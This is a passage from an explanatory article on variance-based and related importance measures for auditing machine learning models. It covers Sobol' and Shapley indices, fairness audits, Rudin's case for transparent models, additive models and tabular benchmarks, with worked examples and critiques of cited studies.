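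Other measures compare the distributions in different ways. *Global sensitivity analysis with dependence measures* includes distance correlation and HSIC, the measure that Novello and colleagues applied to images, and suggests both for screening large numbers of inputs. Some measures work even when the variance is infinite, as it is for the Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. *Kernel-based measures of association between inputs and outputs using ANOVA* (2023) covers infinite variance and gives Sobol' indices as a special case. A classifier's probabilities always have finite variance because they lie between 0 and 1.

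An auditor who cares mainly about extreme outputs can also redefine the output. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) mentions measures based on quantiles or reliability, which help find the inputs that lead a system to fail. The simplest version replaces the output with 1 if it exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. In the insurance example, with a limit of 500 euros, the hazard accounts for 100% of the variance of this new output.

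### Rules for choosing a measure

According to *Variance-based importance measures for machine learning model interpretability*, by Iooss, Chabridon and Thouvenot (2022), the choice of measure should depend on four things:

- whether the relationship between inputs and output is linear
- how many inputs there are
- whether the inputs depend on one another
- whether the user wants to detect influential inputs, rank them or do something else

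Iooss, Chabridon and Thouvenot estimate the measures on a public dataset to illustrate their properties. The table applies the four criteria to the main measures described so far.

| Relationship and inputs | Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, correlated, up to about 20 inputs | Divide R² among the inputs | LMG, or PMVD to give unused inputs zero |
| Linear, correlated, many inputs | Divide R² among the inputs | Johnson indices |
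| Nonlinear, independent | Decide which input to measure first | First-order index |
| Nonlinear, independent | Screen out inputs | Total index |
| Nonlinear, dependent, up to about 20 inputs | Survey all inputs associated with the output | Shapley effects |
| Nonlinear, dependent, up to about 20 inputs | Find the inputs the output depends on | PME |
| Nonlinear, many inputs | Shorten the list first | Morris method or HSIC |

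Dependence is worth checking early because, as Zhu and Apley warn, high correlation can make the most common importance scores unreliable.

For linear models, Clouvel and colleagues compare the measures by five criteria, four of them from Grömping. The shares should add up to the explained variance, none should be negative, inputs with a coefficient of zero should get a share of zero (exclusion), and all other inputs should get a share above zero. The fifth criterion, grouping, is that highly correlated inputs should get similar shares. LMG meets all of these except exclusion, and PMVD meets all except grouping. No measure can fully meet both exclusion and grouping, because an unused input that is almost a copy of a used one would need a share of zero and also a share close to that of the used input. The choice between LMG and PMVD therefore depends on the purpose of the audit.

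In a nuclear reactor example from Clouvel and colleagues, a linear model predicts the neutron flux from the power of 25 fuel assemblies. The squared standardised coefficients, which ignore the correlations between inputs, accounted for only 75% of the variance. Johnson indices gave larger shares to assemblies next to the influential ones. The engineers measured some of the power values and reconstructed the others from them, so part of the correlation between inputs comes from the reconstruction. An auditor would need to know that before concluding anything about the neighbouring assemblies.

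LMG can be infeasible for a model with many inputs, since 34 inputs would require about 17 billion regressions. An analyst can instead compute Johnson indices for all 34 and then LMG for only the ten highest, which reduces the LMG step to 1,023 regressions. However, leaving out correlated inputs changes the LMG shares of those that remain. These measures can also be used for non-numerical outcomes, since the software package by Iooss and colleagues includes importance measures for logistic regression.

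For nonlinear models with many inputs, an analyst can start with the Morris method, which needs relatively few queries. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes one input at a time by a fixed amount, records each change in the output, and repeats this from other starting points. An input's score is the average absolute change in the output per unit change in that input. With ten starting points, a model with 784 inputs needs 7,850 queries, compared with the 786,000 that pick-freeze needed for the digit-recognising network. The standard deviation of the changes shows whether an input's effect varies across the input space, but van Stein and colleagues note that it cannot separate interactions from a curved effect of the input alone. A related method averages squared derivatives, but it does not work for random forests, because their outputs change only in jumps and the derivative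 is zero almost everywhere.

### Comparing the predictions with the data

An auditor who has recorded outcomes can measure importance for both the outcomes and the model's predictions. Iooss (2023), in *Global Importance Measures for Machine Learning Model Interpretability, an Overview*, recommends comparing the two to check whether a model behaves correctly.

Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*, developed a version for classifiers called the Xi-method. Labels such as "shirt" and "sneaker" have no natural order and therefore no variance, so the method compares the probabilities of the labels before and after one input is known:

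$$\xi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l} \big|P(L = l) - P(L = l \mid X_i)\big|\right].$$

If three labels are equally likely, and some value of an input changes their probabilities to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, that value contributes 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/3 to the average. The score is zero only if the label and the input are independent. Borgonovo and colleagues also use squared differences. With two labels, coded 0 and 1, the squared version is twice the numerator of the first-order index, $\operatorname{Var}(P(L = 1 \mid X_i))$.

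Borgonovo and colleagues estimate the scores by dividing each input's range into ten bins and counting the labels in each bin, first with the true labels and then with the predicted ones. A large difference between the two sets of scores in an accurate model would mean that the model predicts well without reproducing the associations in the data. Borgonovo and colleagues give no general threshold for a large difference, because it depends on the application and on the distance used.

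One test of the method used 4,898 wines, each with a quality grade and eleven chemical properties. A random forest predicted the exact grade for 66% of the test wines. The two sets of scores ranked the properties almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.955, and alcohol came first in both. The rank correlation between permutation importance and the scores for the predictions was lower, at 0.709. Permutation importance gave much less importance to density, perhaps because the forest can get similar information from alcohol and sugar, which largely determine a wine's density.

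We can infer little about the rare grades from the high overall agreement. In more than 2,500 predictions, the forest predicted grade 8 only 82 times and grade 4 only 12 times, and it never predicted grade 3, so an auditor would find that it almost never identifies very bad wine. When Borgonovo and colleagues computed scores for each predicted grade separately, every property scored close to zero for grades 4 and 8, because the predictions of these grades hardly varied.

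On 70,000 small pictures of clothes, pixel importances calculated from the true labels and from a neural network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997. The two rankings could hardly differ, because the network was 94% accurate and both calculations therefore used nearly the same data. The most important pixels lay around the edges of the clothes and, for trousers, included the gap between the legs.

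The method also uses only the inputs and the predicted labels, so two networks that give the same labels to the test images get identical scores, even if one recognises trousers by their shape and the other by a mark that happens to appear in the corner of trouser pictures. Detecting that difference requires running the networks on altered images. If past lending decisions were discriminatory, a model that copies them will agree closely with the data.

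### Fairness as a limit on variance shares

Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, proposes specifying fairness by listing the sensitive inputs, such as gender and ethnicity, and limiting how much of the variance in decisions each input and each combination may account for. Combinations matter because an employer may treat women and Black people well on average and still discriminate against Black women. Ruess cites Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of a lawsuit by Black women that failed because the company had hired women, all of them white.

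Shapley-Owen effects extend Shapley effects from single inputs to groups. For a pair, the effect is

$$\mathrm{Sh}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{v \subseteq -\{i,j\}} \binom{d-2}{|v|}^{-1}\big(S^{\mathrm{cl}}_{v\cup\{i,j\}} - S^{\mathrm{cl}}_{v\cup\{i\}} - S^{\mathrm{cl}}_{v\cup\{j\}} + S^{\mathrm{cl}}_v\big),$$

where v runs over the groups that contain neither input. The bracket is the amount that the two inputs explain together beyond what each adds separately to the inputs in v. A positive effect means that the inputs explain more together than apart, and a negative one that they overlap.

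To calculate these effects, Ruess writes the model as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the input distribution. The squared coefficients give the variances, and an analyst can reuse them for any group of inputs without querying the model again. Ruess illustrates the effects with a small logical formula, not a real decision system. In terms of lending, the formula describes a lender with two products. The decision depends only on gender for one product and only on ethnicity for the other. The three inputs (product, gender and ethnicity) are independent, and each takes two equally common values.

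The Shapley effects are 25% for the product and 37.5% each for gender and ethnicity. (Ruess prints half the correct value for the product, which would leave the total below 100%.) The Shapley-Owen effect of gender and ethnicity together is zero, and Ruess concludes from this that the decision may be called "completely unbiased" with respect to the pair.

That conclusion is wrong, because the zero means only that the two inputs do not interact on average. Together they explain 50% of the variance, and the product alone explains none, so the pair has a total index of 100%. This lender decides every application by gender or ethnicity and would still pass a limit on the pair's Shapley-Owen effect. It would also pass another of Ruess's tests, which requires gender and ethnicity to have nearly equal Shapley effects. A limit on the combined influence of several sensitive inputs should apply to their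 total index as a group.

Ruess argues that Shapley-Owen effects are the only way to measure fairness, given a few reasonable conditions. The conditions determine how to divide the variance, but they do not establish that variance measures fairness. Variance can understate a disparity that affects a small minority. Suppose a lender approves 60% of most applicants but only 30% of a group that makes up 2% of them. Group membership then explains 0.7% of the variance in decisions, but would explain 9% if the two groups were equal in size. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.5 in both cases, well below the 0.8 that US guidelines on hiring use as a warning sign of discrimination. Unlike a variance share, the ratio also shows which group is worse off.

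A limit on the Shapley effect of ethnicity can catch indirect discrimination through a proxy such as postcode if the auditor has data on ethnicity, but a limit on its PME would miss it.

### When two methods agree

Auditors often take agreement between several scores as confirmation, but how much it confirms depends on what the methods have in common. Reyero notes in *Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) that refitting, perturbing and averaging out all estimate the total index. If the three agree, the estimates are probably accurate, but the auditor still has only one measure of importance.

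Lu, Riris and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based Prediction, uncertainty quantification and decision-making for IN718 crystallographic texture intensity*, compared two measures, SHAP values and Sobol' indices. Their model predicts how the crystals line up in a nickel alloy that a laser prints layer by layer. A physical formula makes a first prediction and a random forest corrects it. Lu and colleagues explained the correction in terms of four printer settings.

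| Setting | Share of average absolute SHAP values | First-order index | Total index | Difference between the indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan speed | 37% | 0.311 | 0.416 | 0.105 |
| Spacing between laser tracks | 31% | 0.338 | 0.449 | 0.111 |
| Focus offset | 27% | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.103 |
| Laser power | 4% | −0.002 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

SHAP ranks scan speed first, and both Sobol' indices rank the spacing first. Lu and colleagues expected such differences because SHAP averages absolute contributions, while Sobol' indices divide a variance. They also report a correlation of 0.96 between the SHAP values and the last column, which measures interactions. With only four settings, this correlation depends almost entirely on laser power, which is low on both measures. Without laser power, the correlation is only about 0.1.

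Even a perfect correlation would have been weak evidence, because both methods explain the same random forest and both use values of the four settings drawn independently and uniformly between their lowest and highest values in the experiments. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement under a shared distribution is "not independent validation".

In their table of experiments, the scan speeds ranged from 100 to 1,600 millimetres per second, but every experiment above 800 used the full laser power of 400 watts. Uniform sampling puts about 53% of the cases above 800, nearly all at lower power, so more than half of the sampled cases combine a speed and a power that never occurred together in the data. If the forest's corrections are wrong for these cases, they distort both the SHAP values and the Sobol' indices. Recomputing both from the settings actually used would show how much the rankings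 depend on these cases, and printing new samples at high speed and low power would show whether the corrections are right.

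## What a transparent model shows that variance shares do not

Anyone who has a transparent model can calculate its variance shares, but nobody can reconstruct a model from its shares. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a transparent model short enough to compare with its importance table. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

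1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Computing the shares also requires a population. This example uses an invented one in which age, sex and number of prior offences are independent. In it, 10% of people are 18 to 20, 10% are 21 to 23, and 80% are men. Two or three prior offences are recorded for 20% of people, and more than three for another 20%.

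| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 64% | 76% |
| Age | 19% | 36% |
| Sex | 0.5% | 6% |

These numbers are exact, but few readers would guess from sex's first-order index of 0.5% that the rules predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record and no arrest for a woman of the same age and record. The index is small because sex affects predictions only for the youngest tenth of the population.

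### Direction, shape and thresholds

Variance squares every deviation, so the shares omit the direction of an effect. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and have equal variances, each accounts for 50% of the variance in both $Y = X_1 + X_2$ and $Y = X_1 - X_2$. If the inputs are also symmetric around zero, the two outputs have the same distribution, and distribution-based measures such as delta are also the same for both models. If $X_1$ is an applicant's income and $X_2$ their debt, both in standard deviations from the mean, an applicant one standard deviation above the mean on both scores 2 under the first model and 0 under the second.

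The shares omit the shape of an effect too. Take a lender's model that adds an age effect to the effects of other, independent inputs, with applicants' ages uniform between 20 and 70. Each of these age effects has a variance of 0.25, and therefore the same share:

- a straight line that rises by 1.73 points between 20 and 70
- a jump of 1 point at 45
- a U-shaped curve that is 1.68 points higher at both ends than at 45

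Applicants aged 44 and 46 get almost the same score under the straight line, but their scores differ by a full point under the jump. Under the U-shaped curve, the youngest and oldest applicants score the same. A variance share also does not always show where a threshold is, since a penalty for the youngest tenth of applicants has the same share as an equal penalty for the oldest tenth.

Partial dependence and ALE curves recover much of this, so they are worth publishing beside the variance shares. However, they still average over the other inputs. For the rule list, partial dependence gives an average prediction of 0.30 for men and 0.22 for women, but does not show that the whole difference comes from people aged 18 to 20.

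### Reading linear models and small trees

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so a reader can see each effect's direction and its size per unit. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that the readability of such models often depends mainly on having few nonzero coefficients. Scoring systems also restrict the coefficients to small whole numbers. Rudin gives one with five items that predicts an arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and the other three items concern prior arrests. For someone with no points from prior arrests, the estimated risk is 50% at age 22, 26.9% at 30 and 11.9% at 45, which a defendant could check by hand.

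A small decision tree shows the thresholds and the route to every prediction. Common training methods choose the tree's conditions one at a time, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. CORELS instead searches for the rule list that minimises

$$\text{fraction of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Larger trees soon become unreadable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited its trees to six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

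### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve. Many versions also include terms for selected pairs of inputs:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j).$$

For a numerical outcome, g usually leaves the average unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, it converts the probability to log-odds. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns the terms from many small trees, so the curves are step functions. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes how users read additive models, using a plot for each curve and a heat map for each pair. These plots and the constant make up the model, so a reader can find an applicant's value on each plot and add up the heights.

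If the inputs are independent, each curve averages to zero, and no heat map contains anything that one of its inputs could explain alone, the model's terms are the components of its functional ANOVA. An input's first-order index is then its curve's share of the variance, so the importance table can be calculated from the plotted terms. For a classifier, these are shares of the variance in the log-odds.

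The condition on heat maps matters because the same function can have several sets of plots. For example,

$$2X_1 + X_1X_2 = 3X_1 + X_1(X_2 - 1).$$

The curve for $X_1$ has a slope of 2 in the left-hand version and 3 in the right-hand version. If $X_1$ has a mean of 0 and $X_2$ a mean of 1, only the right-hand version is the functional ANOVA, and its slope of 3 is the average effect of $X_1$.

Pair terms, which are drawn as heat maps, make additive models harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that a pair term belongs to two inputs jointly, so a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per input, and no single plot shows an input's whole effect. In a model of bicycle rentals, understanding the effect of the hour took one curve and seven heat maps. The paper instead proposes several curves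 per input, each valid under a simple condition. For example, the curve for the hour peaks at the morning and evening commutes on working days and has one broad peak around midday on days off. Across 24 datasets, these models never did worse than a plain additive model, and they matched or beat EBMs with pair terms on more than half.

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the heat maps EBMs learn are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against domain knowledge, and restricts each one to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms.

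### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute. The argument starts with explanations that imitate the black box. A perfect imitation could replace the original, but one that agrees with it in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

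An imitation can also match the predictions while using different inputs. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race was a relevant input, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. Rudin suggests calling such results "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations.

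Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. In one example, saliency maps highlighted nearly the same pixels of a picture as evidence that it showed a Siberian husky and as evidence that it showed a flute.

Rudin adds practical objections. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and judges who do not know this may fail to allow for it. The score also requires more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

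All this would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate than transparent models, but Rudin argues that they usually are not when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. The rule list above has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

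### Does the argument apply to variance shares?

The criticism that an explanation imitates the model imperfectly does not apply to an exact index, which is calculated from the model itself. The 64% for prior offences is true of the rule list in the assumed population. Estimated indices can be wrong, but more queries reduce the sampling error, whereas a linear imitation of a curved model stays wrong however much data the analyst collects.

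If a score uses only age and criminal history, race can still have a positive Shapley effect. Someone who concludes from this that the formula uses race repeats ProPublica's mistake. PME, or a total index with independent replacement, would give race zero.

Variance shares also address part of Rudin's complaint about the judges. If the vendor allowed queries, a total index of zero under independent replacement would show that a model's output does not depend on the seriousness of the crime over the range tested, but the judge would still not know how far to adjust the score.

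The charge that variance shares are incomplete is harder to answer. Murdoch and colleagues ask for descriptive accuracy and also for relevancy, which they judge by the audience. An exact share may be all an engineer needs to decide which sensor to keep, but a rejected applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, which no share shows. Rudin's phrase "summary statistics" therefore describes variance shares well.

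### When a transparent model is not enough

Some tasks have no accurate model that a person can read. Rudin concedes that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but thinks networks can include some interpretable structure without losing accuracy. Readable models can also be less accurate on tabular data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares boosted trees with logistic regression and single decision trees on seven datasets. The boosted trees had the highest F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) on all seven, leading the better of the two simple models by 0.015 to 0.19.

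A simple form does not guarantee readability either. Nobody can keep 500 coefficients in mind, and Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. Coefficients also depend on units. Consider the score

$$0.001 \times \text{income in euros} - 5 \times \text{late payments},$$

where the standard deviation is 20,000 euros for income and 1 for late payments. The coefficient of income looks negligible, but if the two inputs are independent, income accounts for 94% of the variance.

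Correlation between inputs makes coefficients even harder to interpret. In the model $Y = 2X_1 - X_2$, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, $X_2$ has a negative coefficient, yet cases with a higher $X_2$ tend to have a higher output because $X_1$ is usually higher too. $X_2$ alone explains 46% of the variance, while LMG and the Shapley effects both assign 30% to $X_2$ and 70% to $X_1$. A reader may need both the formula, which shows what happens if someone changes $X_2$ alone, and the shares, which describe how the output varies across real cases.

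Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that interpretability and explainability complement each other. A readable model does not show the relative importance of its inputs or which training examples influenced it most. Leblanc uses Anscombe's quartet, four very different datasets with almost the same regression line, to show how little the line alone reveals about the data. Reading a model also does not establish that it is fair, because inputs that look harmless can carry information about a sensitive one.

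### Accuracy on tabular data in 2025 and 2026

Several comparisons support Rudin's claim that transparent models need not be less accurate. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and concluded that the loss of accuracy is modest for many tabular applications. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs ranked better on average than XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, on a collection of regression datasets.

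The choice of transparent model matters too. Billa and colleagues compared 16 transparent methods, and no black boxes, on 216 datasets. For numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best, and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs were only slightly better than the other methods, and the ranking varied by dataset.

Newer black-box models have widened the gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public ranking on 51 datasets, using Elo ratings as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of comparisons, and a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published the full ranking on October 31, 2026. The last column below shows the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce the model's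 error.

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM | Additive, with pair terms | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest, default settings | Averaged trees | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear | Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 34% |

A tabular foundation model is a large network already trained on many tables, most of them synthetic in the leading models. It takes a new dataset's training rows as part of its input and predicts without further training.

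By these ratings, CatBoost should beat an EBM on about 70% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The last column suggests that the EBM's error is roughly 5% higher than CatBoost's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. The EBM, CatBoost and linear entries each combine several models trained with different settings, which makes the EBM entry harder to interpret than a single EBM. Without this combining, the EBM's rating was 1,220.

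Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against the boosted trees and random forests of 2018, but not against the best models of 2026 on this benchmark. Rudin would object that a benchmark keeps the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while inspecting the models exposed errors in the data and led to much larger improvements. A hospital with messy records might gain more from that process than from a foundation model, but the benchmark does not test this.

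### What people do with readable models

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals, with a bonus for accuracy. Everyone learned that a model was available and that its average error was 80 bicycles. About half also saw the model's curves for temperature, time of day and four other inputs. Most participants then decided whether to rely on the model.

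Slightly more people chose the model when they saw the curves, but the difference was not statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a significant effect. People who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors. Whether people accept a model is also a doubtful test of an explanation, since a good explanation should sometimes persuade them to reject the model.

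In the study of conditional curves, 25 participants answered questions about a model more accurately from those curves than from heat maps. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 100 people, in which longer explanations slowed people's responses and lowered their satisfaction. That result favours short rule lists over EBMs with dozens of plots. It might also favour a table of variance shares, but neither Bohlen and colleagues nor the study of conditional curves tested one.

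### Equally accurate models that rank inputs differently

A transparent model shows how it makes predictions, but another model may predict equally well in a different way. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) found that different algorithms for training additive models sometimes learn different things from the same data, and that the resulting explanations can be contradictory.

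Correlation is one cause. Suppose the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise. The noise and both inputs each have variance 1, and the inputs have a correlation of 0.99. The table compares three linear models.

| Model | Squared error | Error after shuffling $X_1$, relative to before | PME of $X_1$ | Shapley effect of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 1.00 | 3.0 | 50% | 50% |
| $2X_1$ | 1.02 | 8.8 | 100% | 51% |
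| $2X_2$ | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0% | 49% |

With a few hundred rows of data, an analyst could hardly tell which of these models is best. Yet shuffling and PME give $X_1$ all of the importance in one model and none in another. The Shapley effects barely change from one model to the next, because the two inputs carry almost the same information.

In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting a range instead of a single score. They call the error ratio in the third column "model reliance", and compute its lowest and highest values among all models of a given type whose error is close to the best. They call this range "model class reliance". For linear models with an error of at most 1.02 in this example, the range is about 1 to 8.8. If the lowest value were well above 1, every good model of this type would rely on the input, while a highest value near 1 would mean that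 none relies on it much.

ShapleyVIC, which Yilin Ning and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to Shapley-based scores. It samples many nearly optimal models, computes SAGE values for each, and pools them into an average importance with an interval that reflects how much the values vary across models. Both methods cover only the type of model the analyst chooses, so a range for linear models can miss an input that matters only through a curved relationship or an interaction.

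These ranges are useful for drawing conclusions about the data, but not for explaining the one model that rejected an applicant. Having many good models also supports Rudin's case, because one of them is then more likely to be readable.

### Measuring the distance to a readable model

The functional ANOVA can also show how far a black box is from an additive model. Christoph Molnar, Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl, in work published in 2020, describe a model's complexity with three numbers:

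- the number of inputs that affect its predictions
- interaction strength, the share of the variance in its predictions that a sum of one-input effects fails to reproduce
- main effect complexity, roughly the average number of straight segments needed to approximate the one-input curves, with more weight on curves that vary more

With independent inputs, interaction strength is one minus the sum of the first-order indices. The earlier model $2X_1 + X_2 + X_2X_3$ uses three inputs, has an interaction strength of 1/6, and needs one segment per curve. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl suggest searching for models that keep prediction error and these three numbers low, because post-hoc explanations of such models are shorter and more reliable.

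Some black boxes are close to additive, such as the superconductivity network described earlier, for which one-input pieces reproduced 89% of the variance. During training, the conditional-curve method computes a similar figure for how well a sum of one-input curves reproduces a black box. It splits a curve only if the split raises this figure by at least one percentage point, and then fits the curves to the original data. The fitted curves replace the black box, so users don't have to rely on an approximation of it.

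An additive copy that is close to the original model on average can still make large errors in rare cases. A copy that reproduces 99% of the variance could be wrong by three standard deviations for one applicant in 1,000. An auditor should therefore look at the largest differences between the copy and the original as well as the average difference.

A model can have a large interaction strength and still be readable. The rule list for predicting arrests fits in four lines, yet its interaction strength in the invented population is 17%, higher than the superconductivity network's 11%.
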